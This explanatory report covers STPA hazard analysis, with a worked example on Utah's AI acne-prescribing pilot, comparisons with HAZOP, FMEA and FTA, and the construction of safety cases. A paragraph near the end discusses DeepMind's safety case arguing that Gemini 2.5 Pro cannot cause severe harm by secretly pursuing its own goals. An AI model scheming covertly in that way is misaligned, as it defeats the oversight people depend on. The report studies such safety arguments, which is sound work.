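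SC-3 doesn't specify who should find out or how. Leveson and Thomas think that choosing a solution this early can make people overlook better ones.

### Step 2: the control structure

The control structure is a model of who or what directs each process, and of the feedback that returns. Analysts usually draw it with the most authority at the top. In words, the acne pilot looks like this:

- **The state** directs the company. Its AI office and licensing division permit the pilot and decide whether physicians may check less. They receive monthly reports, figures on how often the AI and the physicians agree, and news of any adverse event within 24 hours.
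- **The company** directs the AI by choosing the medicines, setting the exclusions and updating the software. It receives test results and the physicians' corrections.
- **The physicians** approve, reject or correct the AI's prescriptions. They see the patient's record and photographs, the cases that the app passes to them, and messages from patients.
- **The AI** issues prescriptions to the pharmacist or refers patients to a physician. It receives the questionnaire, the face scan and the weekly check-ins that KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes.
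- **The pharmacist** dispenses the medicine, and **the patient** puts it on their skin.

The state is more than one controller. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can't grant such an agreement alone and has to work with the agency that regulates the industry. A more detailed model would show the office and the agency separately, so that analysts could examine what happens if they disagree.

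The model shows who has authority over whom, but this doesn't mean that instructions are always followed. For example, a pharmacist can refuse to dispense a cream, and a patient can leave it unused.

Each controller has a process model, which is its beliefs about the process it directs or, for software, the data it acts on, such as that a patient is 24, has moderate acne and isn't pregnant. A process model can be wrong because the feedback was wrong, or because the patient has changed since the feedback was collected.

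### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because it is missing, given when it should not be, badly timed, or applied for the wrong length of time. For each command in the control structure, the analyst looks for situations in which each of these four problems would be dangerous.

The table does this for the AI's command "issue prescription" in the second stage, when prescriptions go straight to the pharmacist. The command includes renewals, which the state's agreement also allows. Suppose one of the creams contains a retinoid, a relative of vitamin A that doctors usually avoid prescribing during pregnancy.

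| How the command is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | UCA-1: the AI neither issues a prescription nor refers the patient when their acne needs treatment | H-2 |
| Given when it should not be | UCA-2: the AI issues a retinoid prescription while the patient is pregnant | H-1 |
| Given when it should not be | UCA-3: the AI issues an acne prescription when the patient has a different skin disease | H-1, H-2 |
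| Badly timed | UCA-4: the AI issues a prescription before the patient has finished listing their allergies | H-1 |
| Applied for too long | UCA-5: the AI keeps a prescription in force after the patient has reported a severe reaction | H-1 |
| Applied too briefly | UCA-6: the AI ends a prescription before the treatment has had time to work | H-2 |

The last two rows apply because a prescription with refills stays in force for a while. The analyst would leave them out for an instantaneous command, such as firing a missile.

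Each entry lists the controller, the command and the situation that makes the command dangerous. The situation matters most, because issuing a retinoid prescription is fine for many patients. An entry such as "the AI malfunctions" would be useless, since the AI could be working as designed in all six rows.

The analyst then turns each unsafe control action into a requirement. For UCA-2, the AI must not issue a retinoid prescription while the patient is pregnant. This is stricter than a rule to reject anyone who reports a pregnancy on the questionnaire.

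The links to hazards also help analysts check their work. Suppose someone suggests another row, in which the AI prescribes an antibiotic gel for so long that resistant bacteria spread to other people. That is clearly bad, but both hazards concern only the patient, so the row can't be linked to either. The team has found a gap in its list of hazards and should go back to step 1. Leveson and Thomas expect such gaps and tell analysts to revise the list as they go.

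A full analysis would repeat the exercise for every other command, including the pharmacist's "dispense" and the state's "allow the next stage".

### Step 4: loss scenarios

A loss scenario describes what could cause an unsafe control action or stop a safe command from working.

**Scenario 1: the patient becomes pregnant.** A woman correctly reports that she isn't pregnant, and the AI prescribes a retinoid cream. Two months later she is pregnant. The weekly check-in covers her skin but not pregnancy (this gap is invented for the example, and the real check-in may well cover both). The AI's process model is now out of date, so the AI renews the prescription, which is UCA-2.

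A physician who reviews the renewal sees the same record and agrees with the AI, so this case would help the company reach its target of 95% agreement. Agreement is good evidence that the AI reads a record the way a physician would, but it can't reveal a mistake in the record.

The team might respond by requiring the app to ask about pregnancy before every renewal. Anyone who later wonders why the question is there can trace it back through the scenario to UCA-2, then to H-1 and L-1. An engineer who wants to shorten the check-in can see what removing the question would risk.

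**Scenario 2: the patient keeps using a cancelled medicine.** The AI correctly prescribes a gel, but the patient reacts unexpectedly and reports severe burning. The app passes the case to a physician, who cancels the prescription, and the pharmacist stops the refills. The patient still has most of a tube at home and keeps using it, because a friend said acne gels always sting at first. No one tells the patient to stop, because the physician assumes the app has done so and the app's designers assumed the physician would.

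No one gave an unsafe command in this scenario, but the physician's correct command never reached the person holding the gel, so H-1 continued. The team could require whoever cancels a prescription to tell the patient directly and confirm that the patient has stopped using the gel. An analyst who studied only the AI would probably have missed this problem, since the AI did nothing wrong.

### When physicians check less

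The pilot's control structure changes at each stage. UCA-3 would occur, for example, if the AI mistook rosacea, another cause of facial redness, for acne and prescribed a gel that irritates it. In the first stage, a physician who recognises the rosacea can reject the prescription before the patient gets it. In the second, the patient might use the gel for a week before a physician looks at the case. In the third, a month might pass, and there is a 90% chance that the case won't be sampled for review. A patient who reports a side effect will still get a review, but some patients will assume that their acne is just getting worse.

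Sampling works better against a fault that recurs. If the AI makes the same mistake in *k* prescriptions in a month, and the 10% sample is random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 1 − 0.9^*k*. That is 41% for five mistakes and 65% for ten. The AI would have to make the mistake 22 times in a month for the chance to reach 90%, and the physician would still have to recognise it.

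The team therefore has to redo the analysis before each stage. In the first stage, "issue prescription" is only a proposal, which takes effect when the physicians give the "approve" command. In the second, physicians correct prescriptions after they are issued, so a correction can come too late. In the third, most prescriptions are issued without any command from a physician, and SC-3, which requires someone to notice a harmful medicine, depends mainly on the patient. A team that reused its first analysis would wrongly assume that two physicians still check each prescription.

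The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to have an effective plan to monitor and minimise "both identified and potential risks". Such a plan would need updating at each stage for the same reason.

The state also has a feedback problem. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100, because at that rate a group of 100 patients would have no such events about 5% of the time. Physicians could also stop bad prescriptions for these patients, so the good results would be partly due to the physicians, yet the state would use those results to decide whether physicians can reduce their oversight. The agreement rate helps because it reflects how often physicians would have changed a prescription. But 95% agreement still allows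 one disagreement in every 20 prescriptions, and the rate doesn't show how serious those disagreements were.

### What STPA leaves out

STPA doesn't produce probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that failure probabilities only make sense for random events, and that software and people don't fail randomly. To show how wrong such figures can be, they cite a manufacturer's estimate that its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, when two malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

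Their argument is weaker for an AI that handles thousands of similar cases. Researchers can measure how often it misreads a rash, at least while the mix of patients stays roughly the same. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the company already reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases.

A team with limited time also needs a rough idea of how likely each harm is. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could lead to, which would put the pregnancy scenario near the top. But skin absorbs very little retinoid from a cream, so the harm in that scenario is unlikely, while redness and peeling are common. To weigh these harms against each other, the team needs medical data that STPA doesn't provide.

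STPA can't prove that an analysis is complete either. Leveson and Thomas overstate this when they write that including software and human operators ensures that the analysis covers "all potential causal factors in losses". The four ways a command can be unsafe cover the possibilities fairly well, but the analyst still has to think of the situations, and nothing in the method would have forced them to think of pregnancy. The analyst can also leave a command out of the control structure. The example has no entry for a patient who gives their cream to a 15-year-old brother, although the pilot is only for adults.

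The results also depend on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers have some control over, but people can disagree about what that is. If the company drew the boundary around its own software, the pharmacist and the patient would be outside it, and the analysis would probably leave out the scenario with the leftover gel. If the state drew it around all skin care in Utah, the analysis would include new hazards, such as missed skin cancers. A dermatologist who sees a patient about acne might notice a suspicious mole on their neck or back, but the app only scans the face. The pilot could also prevent some missed cancers, because the company hopes the app will give dermatologists more time for patients at risk of skin cancer, but an analysis of the app alone would include neither effect.

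## Does STPA find hazards that other methods miss?

People using STPA have repeatedly found serious problems that users of older methods had missed. As Leveson's theory predicts, most of these problems involve missing feedback, wrong assumptions about what people will do, or software that works as designed. But people who develop or teach STPA ran many of the comparisons, and several comparisons used systems on which an older method had already failed.

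### A fertiliser plant

Leveson considers a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP so far. Before the plant opened, a HAZOP team whose leaders had decades of practice analysed its system for removing carbon dioxide, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The team produced 436 actions, mostly about things like alarms, interlocks and blocked flows. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team had not identified that a valve supplying seal gas needed to close whenever a unit called the methanator shut down.

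A qualified STPA team that didn't know about the fire then analysed the same system, using only design information from before the plant opened. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the plant less well. According to Leveson, it still identified the causes of the fire and the changes that would have prevented it. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves, but the HAZOP team had not adequately considered missing feedback, unsafe software logic or conflicting commands from different controllers.

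The blinding is good, and the difference in effort favoured HAZOP, but the choice of plant biased the comparison towards STPA. When the STPA team started work, the researchers already knew that HAZOP had missed the cause of a fire there, so HAZOP could not outperform STPA on that flaw. Even if the two methods were equally good, each with an independent 70% chance of finding any given flaw, STPA would find 70% of the flaws that HAZOP missed, and HAZOP would find none of them. Choosing plants where STPA had missed something would make HAZOP look just as superior.

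The study is good evidence that an STPA team can find a serious flaw that an expert HAZOP team missed, but it doesn't show how often HAZOP teams find flaws that STPA teams miss. Leveson doesn't say how many of the 436 HAZOP actions the STPA team also produced, so the smaller team may have missed a lot.

Leveson created STPA, so she is not an independent source, and the study she describes may not be independent either. Her citation for the study is garbled, but it appears to list John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with her, as a co-author.

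### Aircraft

Thomas also co-wrote the largest evaluation in aviation. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 FAA specialists, along with experts from NASA, the UN's aviation agency and the European and Brazilian regulators, learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard safety process. They then compared their results with flaws found in operation, which nobody had told them about beforehand.

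The participants found real flaws that the original teams had overlooked. Thomas and Van Houdt don't say how many flaws there were, how many participants found each one, or how many nobody found. Most of their findings are survey answers. On each question, more than two-thirds of those who answered agreed, and everyone thought STPA offered something beyond current practice.

People can rate a method highly without doing better with it. In *A controlled experiment on component fault trees*, 18 people from industry and universities tried ordinary fault trees and the newer component fault trees. They rated the modelling capacities of component fault trees favourably, but the number of correct solutions they produced did not differ significantly between the two methods.

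Most of the aviation experts also believed that STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current methods. Two of these aircraft crashed after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (Rose, 2024) identifies an assumption that the original assessment missed. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a faulty MCAS command as a runaway stabiliser, but the checklist for a runaway described continuous movement. MCAS moved the stabiliser by a limited amount, then started again five seconds after pilots countered the movement.

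STPA might have revealed this assumption, because an analyst would ask when pilots might fail to switch the system off and what they would believe at the time. But Rose found it by studying the crashes, and the experts in the survey also knew about them. Rose ends by asking whether STPA can help with such gaps.

Thomas and Van Houdt also summarise about 60 earlier uses of STPA in aviation, nearly all favourable. A few of these provide better evidence than the survey.

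Rolls-Royce applied STPA to an engine controller that had already passed the standard safety assessment, independent reviews and two years of flight tests. STPA found a catastrophic failure with a single cause and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, which led to several late design changes. Companies don't make such changes lightly, so at least some of the findings mattered. Researchers later used the same controller to compare STPA with the standard aviation processes, and the STPA users found flaws that teams using the standard processes had missed. The summary omits the number of teams and whether those using the standard processes analysed the controller afresh.

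The evidence from other aircraft is more impressive. Their controllers had the same intended functions, but companies had developed them and regulators had approved them without STPA. Twice, both engines of an aircraft shut down unexpectedly in ways that the earlier STPA analysis had described. The changes to software and procedures after the second shutdown matched those that the STPA analysts had recommended years before. This is close to a real prediction, although the analysis covered different controllers and the judgement that everything matched comes from Thomas.

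In 2020 Thomas reported a test in which separate professional teams applied STPA, FTA and FMEA to an automated cooling system. None of the teams knew about the incidents that occurred after the system went into use. Only STPA revealed the critical design flaws. This test was fairer than the fertiliser study because people using the older methods got a fresh attempt. But the system's original designers had already missed its flaws, and the summary doesn't give the number of teams or the time they had.

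In a 2017 study, two expert teams separately analysed a drone with automatic collision avoidance. One used STPA and the other used functional hazard analysis, a standard aviation method that starts from the ways each function could go wrong. The functional hazard analysis team found only about a quarter of the known scenarios of unsafe coordination. It missed every scenario in five of the nine types, which made up about 45% of the total, and 55% of the scenarios in the other four types. But the list of known scenarios came from the STPA analysis, so the comparison could not count any that the STPA team missed.

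Engineers at the helicopter maker Bell planned to add their STPA results to their existing analyses, but found that functional hazard analysis had no way to represent some of the unsafe behaviours STPA had identified. This was a limitation of functional hazard analysis itself, which a more skilled team or a luckier choice of system would not have removed.

### An experiment with students

To compare methods fairly, researchers need to assign people to methods and choose the systems without knowing which method will do well. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) came closer to this. The researchers randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The systems were a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used FTA on one system,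 FMEA on another and STPA on the third, in a different combination from the other groups. For each task, the students had two hours of training and then up to two hours to write safety requirements for the software. The students didn't know what the researchers expected to find.

| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
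| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| FTA | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The first column, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call "recall", gives each group's share of everything the students wrote down, so the three figures add up to 100%. Recall normally means the share of real problems that a method finds. Here, a hazard that all three groups missed doesn't lower any of the figures, and a pointless requirement counts as much as a vital one.

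STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA but took about 23% longer, so it produced only about 10% more per minute. It produced about 45% more per minute than FTA, but we would expect a fault tree to produce a narrower list because it starts from one unwanted event.

STPA and FMEA differ only slightly in the types of requirement they cover. The researchers also based their types partly on Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which includes missing feedback. That could favour STPA, because analysts using it are told to look for missing feedback.

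The difference in the number of requirements was statistically significant, but it was based on only three lists per method, because each group combined its members' work into one list. One unusually good group could therefore have changed the results a lot. The students were also beginners, and professionals may be faster. Thomas and Van Houdt cite the defence company L3Harris, which reported finding relevant hazards six times faster with STPA than with standard techniques.

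Longer lists don't necessarily contain more serious hazards. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* describes the use of FMEA in two hospitals. Staff at one listed 378 possible failures and judged 18 unacceptable, while staff at the other listed 184 and judged 42 unacceptable. The hospitals may simply have had different problems, but the longer list still contained fewer unacceptable failures.

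### Google's pilot

Google has used STPA to prevent outages. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) summarises a 2021 account of Google's pilot by Falzone and Thomas. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and identified defects. If they had done the analysis at the start, it "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

That would be an excellent result for less than a year of one person's work. But the judgement was made after the incidents, which makes it weaker evidence than a prediction. Someone who knows how an outage happened can easily see it in a vaguely worded scenario. Finding a defect also prevents an outage only if somebody fixes it, and before the outage engineers would have had many other defects to spend their time on. Two good engineers who spent five months examining the same service in another way might also have found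 the same defects.

Google could test this better by having its engineers record, date and rank their scenarios before anything goes wrong. A second team would do the same with another method. After a year, reviewers who didn't know which list came from which team would compare both lists with the year's outages and count the outages that appeared on neither. The main difficulty is that engineers would fix the worst problems immediately, so the best predictions would never come true. Reviewers could partly correct for this by also counting the fixes that engineers considered worth making.

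Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) report in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* that later STPA analyses, each taking some weeks of engineers' time, found hundreds of scenarios before they caused outages. They describe one outage in detail, but don't compare STPA with another method or say how many of the scenarios were serious.

Google has a program that reduces a service's computing quota when the service doesn't use all of it. In 2021 the program received a wrong figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. Google delayed such reductions for several weeks so that people could object, but nothing notified anyone of this one. The reduction took effect and caused a major outage.

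Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that engineers had paid a lot of attention to how the program calculated quotas and much less to the information it received. STPA directs analysts to examine that information. An FMEA analyst could also have asked what would happen if the usage figure was wrong, but would have been less likely to notice the missing notification, because no component was supposed to send one. The article doesn't make clear whether engineers identified the problem before or after the outage.

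### Do separate teams find the same hazards?

When a study compares one STPA team with one HAZOP team, differences between their hazard lists can come from the teams as well as the methods. If two HAZOP teams would also have produced very different lists, the difference between the STPA and HAZOP lists might have little to do with STPA.

Overlap between teams also gives a rough idea of how many hazards they all missed. Suppose two teams each find 40 hazards, and 20 of these are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so perhaps it found half of all hazards, which would put the total at 80. Together the teams found 60, leaving about 20 that nobody found. The true number missed is probably higher, because some hazards are obvious to everyone and others are hard for anyone to spot.

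Thomas and Van Houdt report that people with standard STPA training consistently found the flaws in the engine controller, including the catastrophic one. This is encouraging, but they give no figures. Finding the same known flaws is also easier than producing the same complete list. In the Stuttgart experiment, the three STPA groups contributed similar shares of the requirements, but each group studied a different system, so their lists can't be compared item by item.

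For FMEA, researchers have compared analysts' lists of possible failures with records of what went wrong. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied teams at two English hospitals that analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The teams had listed the types of 13 of the 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over the previous three years. Of the other nine, seven were missed doses, the most common type of incident in the records, and in two a doctor had prescribed the wrong route.

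Surprisingly, both teams omitted missed doses, an obvious danger. An STPA analyst would have to consider what happens when a nurse doesn't give the drug, and the guide word "no" would prompt a HAZOP team to do the same. This is easy to say in hindsight, and nobody tried either method on these antibiotics. Incident reports are an imperfect standard because staff don't report everything, but they are better than another team's list because they come from outside the analysis.

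Shebl and colleagues also criticise the way FMEA teams rank failures. Teams score severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores. A failure with scores of 3, 8 and 8 gets 192, and so does one with 8, 3 and 8, even though the second is much more severe. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first total but only 24 to the second. A team could therefore find the most important hazard but rank it too low.

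STPA's results depend on skill too. Google started teaching it in 2021 with a class of 40 and later developed its own training, although plenty of teaching materials and outside consultants were already available. Thomas and Van Houdt recommend a facilitator with years of experience on large projects and warn that success is limited without one. This is in some tension with their report that people with standard training get consistent results.

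Unfavourable results for STPA are easy to dismiss by blaming the team's inexperience. Leveson objects, fairly, that many published comparisons set expert HAZOP teams against inexperienced STPA teams. But if people judge an STPA team's competence by whether it found the hazard, no result can count against STPA. Researchers need to decide who is qualified before they see the results. A company without an expert facilitator also needs to know how well its own staff would do, which it can't learn from a comparison between experts.

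### Language models as analysts

Mylius suggests that a systematic method would let language models take over more of the analysis from human experts. STPA seems well suited to this, since much of the work is asking the same four questions about each command.

*Integrating STPA with Large Language Models* recommends a limited role for language models, using the example of a household smoke alarm. A language model might generate a scenario in which, after a power cut, the alarm could return to its normal display before anything has checked that it can still detect smoke. The analyst would then use a model of the real alarm to check whether the parts exist, whether the alarm can get into that state, and whether this would break a safety constraint. The danger is that people will mistake a long, well-written list of scenarios for a complete one.

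The paper is conceptual and has no error rates, but it proposes sensible things to measure, including the share of known hazards that the model finds, the number of false alarms, the effect of rewording the prompt and the time experts need to check the output. Checking could take up much of the time saved. If a model suggests 500 unsafe control actions and an expert needs six minutes for each, checking will take 50 hours. That may be worthwhile if 25 of the suggestions are real and new, but not if the expert would have found the same 25 in a day.

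Language models also make some of the usual tests less useful. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted items, but a count means little when a model can produce hundreds more on request. Agreement between lists is also harder to interpret. Ten runs of the same model could produce similar lists, but they may all miss the same hazards, so the overlap would make the lists look more complete than they are.

A model is also harder to keep blind to known accidents than a human team. The team may know nothing about a fire at a fertiliser plant, but the model's training data may include reports of it. If a model is given the design of the 737 MAX and identifies the problem with MCAS, its answer may come only from accounts of the crashes. A fair test would need unpublished flaws, such as those in a company's confidential incident records.

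## How is a safety argument built from a hazard analysis?

A safety argument has to show that the developers have dealt with the hazards in their analysis. Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, make the argument follow the analysis step by step, so that each finding gets its own claim. It would be quicker to cite a whole fault tree as evidence for a claim such as "the risk of fire is acceptably low", but they object that this gives reviewers a large analysis without explaining how it supports the claim.

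### Three modules

Gleirscher and Carlan's pattern consists of three modules, which are reusable pieces of argument with blanks for the details of a particular system.

Module M contains the claims that the developers have mitigated the hazards. It covers single failures that are dangerous by themselves, which analysts look for with FMEA, and dangerous events in the system as a whole, which analysts study with FTA or STPA.

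Module CR, for causal reasoning, follows the logic of whichever method the analysts used. After an FTA, it has a claim for each combination of failures likely enough to matter, stating that a design change has eliminated the combination or made it rare enough. After an FMEA, it has a claim for each failure with a high risk score. After an STPA, its claims lead from an accident to the hazards that could cause it, then to the unsafe control actions, and then to the design measures that prevent those actions.

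For each countermeasure, Module HC contains the claim that the engineers derived a requirement from the analysis, built something to meet it, and verified the result.

Gleirscher and Carlan's example is a train door controller, where one dangerous event is the train leaving with its doors open. According to the fault tree, this could happen if an optical encoder and the additional infrared sensors are faulty, so the engineers choose more robust sensors. The FMEA shows that the controller might also calculate the wrong door position. The robust sensors help with this too, and the engineers add a fault detector. Module HC then needs evidence that they specified, built and verified the detector. Both branches rely on the same sensors, so a flaw in the sensors would weaken both.

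The example uses only FTA and FMEA, so it doesn't show how well the STPA version works. Gleirscher and Carlan also interpret one of the STPA version's main claims as a reduction in the probability of accidents, although STPA doesn't produce probabilities.

The FTA and FMEA versions have a different weakness. They include only findings that the analysts ranked as likely or risky enough, and those rankings can be unreliable. Shebl and colleagues found no significant correlation between FMEA scores and those in a hospital trust's incident database, where severity and probability were much lower. If analysts scored a serious failure too low, it would be left out of the argument, and someone reading the diagram would not know that the analysts had found it.

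### From "safe to deploy" to evidence

Mylius describes a longer chain, designed for STPA and written in CAE. The table applies his eight steps to one unsafe control action from the acne pilot, UCA-2, in which the AI issues a retinoid prescription while the patient is pregnant. As before, the analysis is invented.

| Step | Mylius's chain | Acne pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim that the system is safe to deploy in a certain context | The second stage of the pilot is acceptably safe for adults with mild to moderate acne |
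| 2 | Divide this claim by loss | The pilot is safe if it prevents L-1 and L-2 |
| 3 | Claim that each loss is prevented | The treatment does not injure a patient or an unborn child (L-1) |
| 4 | Argue that preventing the hazards prevents the loss | L-1 cannot happen unless a patient has a medicine that is harmful for them to use (H-1) |
| 5 | Argue that specific control actions prevent each hazard | The AI's "issue prescription" command, used correctly, helps prevent H-1 |
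| 6 | Identify how each control action could be unsafe | The AI does not issue a retinoid prescription while the patient is pregnant (UCA-2) |
| 7 | Address the loss scenarios behind each unsafe control action | The AI does not renew a retinoid because its record of the patient is out of date |
| 8 | Give evidence that mitigations are in place or requirements are met | The app asks about pregnancy before every renewal, and the AI acts on the answer |

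This is one path through a full argument, which would branch at nearly every step to cover each of the other losses, hazards, commands and scenarios.

Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, had already built a similar chain in GSN, also for a train door. One of their hazards is the door closing on a person in the doorway. This could happen if the controller doesn't issue the "open" command while someone is there, perhaps because its process model doesn't cover that situation. They therefore require the controller to issue "open" whenever someone is in the doorway and the door is partly open.

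Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani's argument ends with the claim that engineers have implemented and verified this requirement, because gathering evidence for it isn't part of STPA. Gleirscher and Carlan's module HC would continue the argument from there. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani also go straight from hazards to unsafe control actions, without a separate level for the commands. Ahlbrecht, Sprockhoff and Durak (2024), in *A system-theoretic assurance framework for safety-driven systems engineering*, added that level so that reviewers could more easily spot a command that nobody had analysed. Mylius, who cites their work, also includes this level.

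Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani include an explicit assumption at most levels, which Mylius's eight steps lack. For instance, they assume that the control structure gives analysts the knowledge they need to identify unsafe control actions. Some of their assumptions are too generous. They assume that "identifying and elaborating" the causes of an unsafe control action mitigates it, but identifying a cause doesn't remove it.

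All of these STPA chains put loss scenarios under unsafe control actions, but in some scenarios nobody gives an unsafe command. In the earlier example of the leftover gel, the physician correctly cancelled the prescription, but the patient kept using the tube at home. That scenario leads to H-1 without any unsafe control action, so a team that followed Mylius's steps literally would have nowhere to put it. The team could attach the scenario directly to H-1, or it could add "tell the patient to stop" to the control structure as a separate command, so that failing to give it would be an unsafe control action.

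### The evidence for one claim

Step 8 in the table needs several kinds of evidence. Following module HC, the company would first have to show that it had turned the scenario into a precise requirement. For example, before renewing a retinoid, the app must ask whether the patient is pregnant and refer anyone who answers "yes" or "not sure" to a physician. The company would then need design records showing that the released version of the app does this. Finally, it would need tests in which a simulated patient answers "no" at the first prescription and "yes" at the renewal, and logs showing that the AI never renewed a retinoid without a recent answer.

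Even if all of this is in order, a pregnant patient could still get a retinoid because she doesn't know she is pregnant or doesn't want to tell an app. The claim in step 6 is about whether she is pregnant, but the tests only cover what she tells the app. To close this gap, the company would need to find out how often patients' answers are wrong, perhaps by comparing a sample of them with medical records.

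Utah has faced a similar question in a different pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic's AI should have to see a patient's full medical record, rather than only a record of the medicines pharmacies have dispensed. The office notes that a full record may contain facts a patient may not volunteer, such as a recent pregnancy.

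It nevertheless decided against requiring the full record, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who decline why. It argued that the list of eligible medicines already excludes those for which a full record would matter most. A safety case would then rely much less on the claim that the AI's information is up to date, and much more on the claim that the list contains only suitable medicines.

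The office also proposed screening questions before each refill of three drugs that reduce blood clotting. A patient who reports unusual bruising, for example, would go to a physician. Doctronic would have to document that it had implemented these safeguards. This would support the claim that the questions are in place, but not the claim that they identify patients who are bleeding.

The chain also helps people see which claim a test result supports. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew during the first five months. Like the agreement rate in the acne pilot, this figure is evidence about how the AI reads a record, not about whether the record is true.

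### Following a change through the argument

A safety case also has to stay correct when the system changes. Kelly and McDermid observe in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that many existing safety cases leave their context and assumptions unstated, so working out what a change affects becomes "detective work". Mylius argues that a safety case built from STPA avoids much of this work because each claim is linked to the part of the analysis it came from.

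Suppose the acne company wants to add a ninth medicine, an antibiotic pill that makes skin burn more easily in the sun. The list of medicines determines what "issue prescription" can do, so the team would review every claim under that command. It would also review the claims about the pharmacist's "dispense" command and the physicians' reviews. It probably wouldn't need to review the claims about how the state receives its monthly reports. Without the links, someone would have to reread the whole safety case or rely on memory to find the affected claims.

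But the links only lead to existing claims, so a team that checked only those would miss the sunburn. None of those claims mentions sunlight, because the original analysis covered eight creams and gels and nobody thought it mattered. To add the missing branch, the team would first have to repeat the STPA for the new medicine and ask when "issue prescription" would now be unsafe, such as when the patient works outdoors.

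Ahlbrecht and colleagues keep the design, the STPA and the safety case in a single computer model. In earlier work, they used software to detect when a design change requires a change to the analysis. A second function, to show which parts of the safety case then need updating, was still a proposal in 2024.

### Arguing that the list is complete

Whenever the argument divides a claim into smaller ones, it assumes that the smaller claims cover everything that matters. Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and examining assurance cases, requires the developer to state this assumption as a side-claim and support it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives an example about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, in which three claims about separate activities imply a larger claim only if the activities follow one another without delay.

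The acne chain needs a side-claim at step 2 that L-1 and L-2 are the only losses that matter. This side-claim is false because the example left out L-3, the theft of photographs and health data. The company would have to add L-3 or narrow the top claim to patients' health. Further down, the chain would also need side-claims that the analysts had found every relevant hazard, command, unsafe control action and loss scenario.

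Counting the losses, there are five lists. If each had an independent 90% chance of being complete, the chance that all five were complete would be 0.9^5, or about 59%. The 90% is invented, and the real chance for all five might be higher because a team that is careful about one list is probably careful about the others. Some omissions are also harmless. Still, strong evidence at the bottom of the tree does not make the lists more likely to be complete.

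A safety argument can depend heavily on one supporting claim, as Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows. DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The argument assumes that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges the stealth requirement with the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. The outage shows that a single change can cause enormous harm under ordinary oversight, though because it was an accident, it doesn't prove that a model could do the same on purpose without stealth. DeepMind's paper offers little evidence that a model couldn't.

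One possible response is a second argument about the analysis itself. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides a template with six claims. Three are that the analysts were suitably qualified, followed an appropriate process and used adequate criteria for judging risk. The other three are that the analysis identified all relevant scenarios, all credible causes and all potential controls. Suggested evidence includes minutes of review meetings, simulations, and reports of incidents during operation.

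According to the template, completeness is hard to demonstrate, so developers should instead show that they used all reasonable means to achieve it. This standard is sensible but weaker than the claims it supports. Meeting minutes can show that experts discussed the list, and simulations can reveal surprises, but only in the situations someone chose to simulate. Incident reports are better evidence because they don't depend on the analysts' imagination, but they are available only after the system is in use.

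Doctronic's list of about 190 medicines shows the limits of expert review. Before the pilot began, several Utah-licensed clinical experts examined the list, and the company removed the medicines they considered too risky. Members of the state's pharmacy and medicine boards later raised concerns about some that remained. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy then proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and others in its class. The first experts may have missed the hazard, or they may have considered flecainide and judged the risk acceptable. Either way, the company could have truthfully claimed that qualified people had reviewed the list while flecainide was still on it.

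Feakins and colleagues write that it is currently unclear which hazardous events frontier AI developers should identify, and that some definitions of a hazard leave out whole types of harm to keep the analysis focused. A developer using such a definition could truthfully claim to have found every hazard without having considered those harms. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends using risk models, which estimate how events could lead to harm, as evidence that a developer has identified all key hazards. This would help more if a separate team built the models than if the team that wrote the hazard list also chose which events to model.

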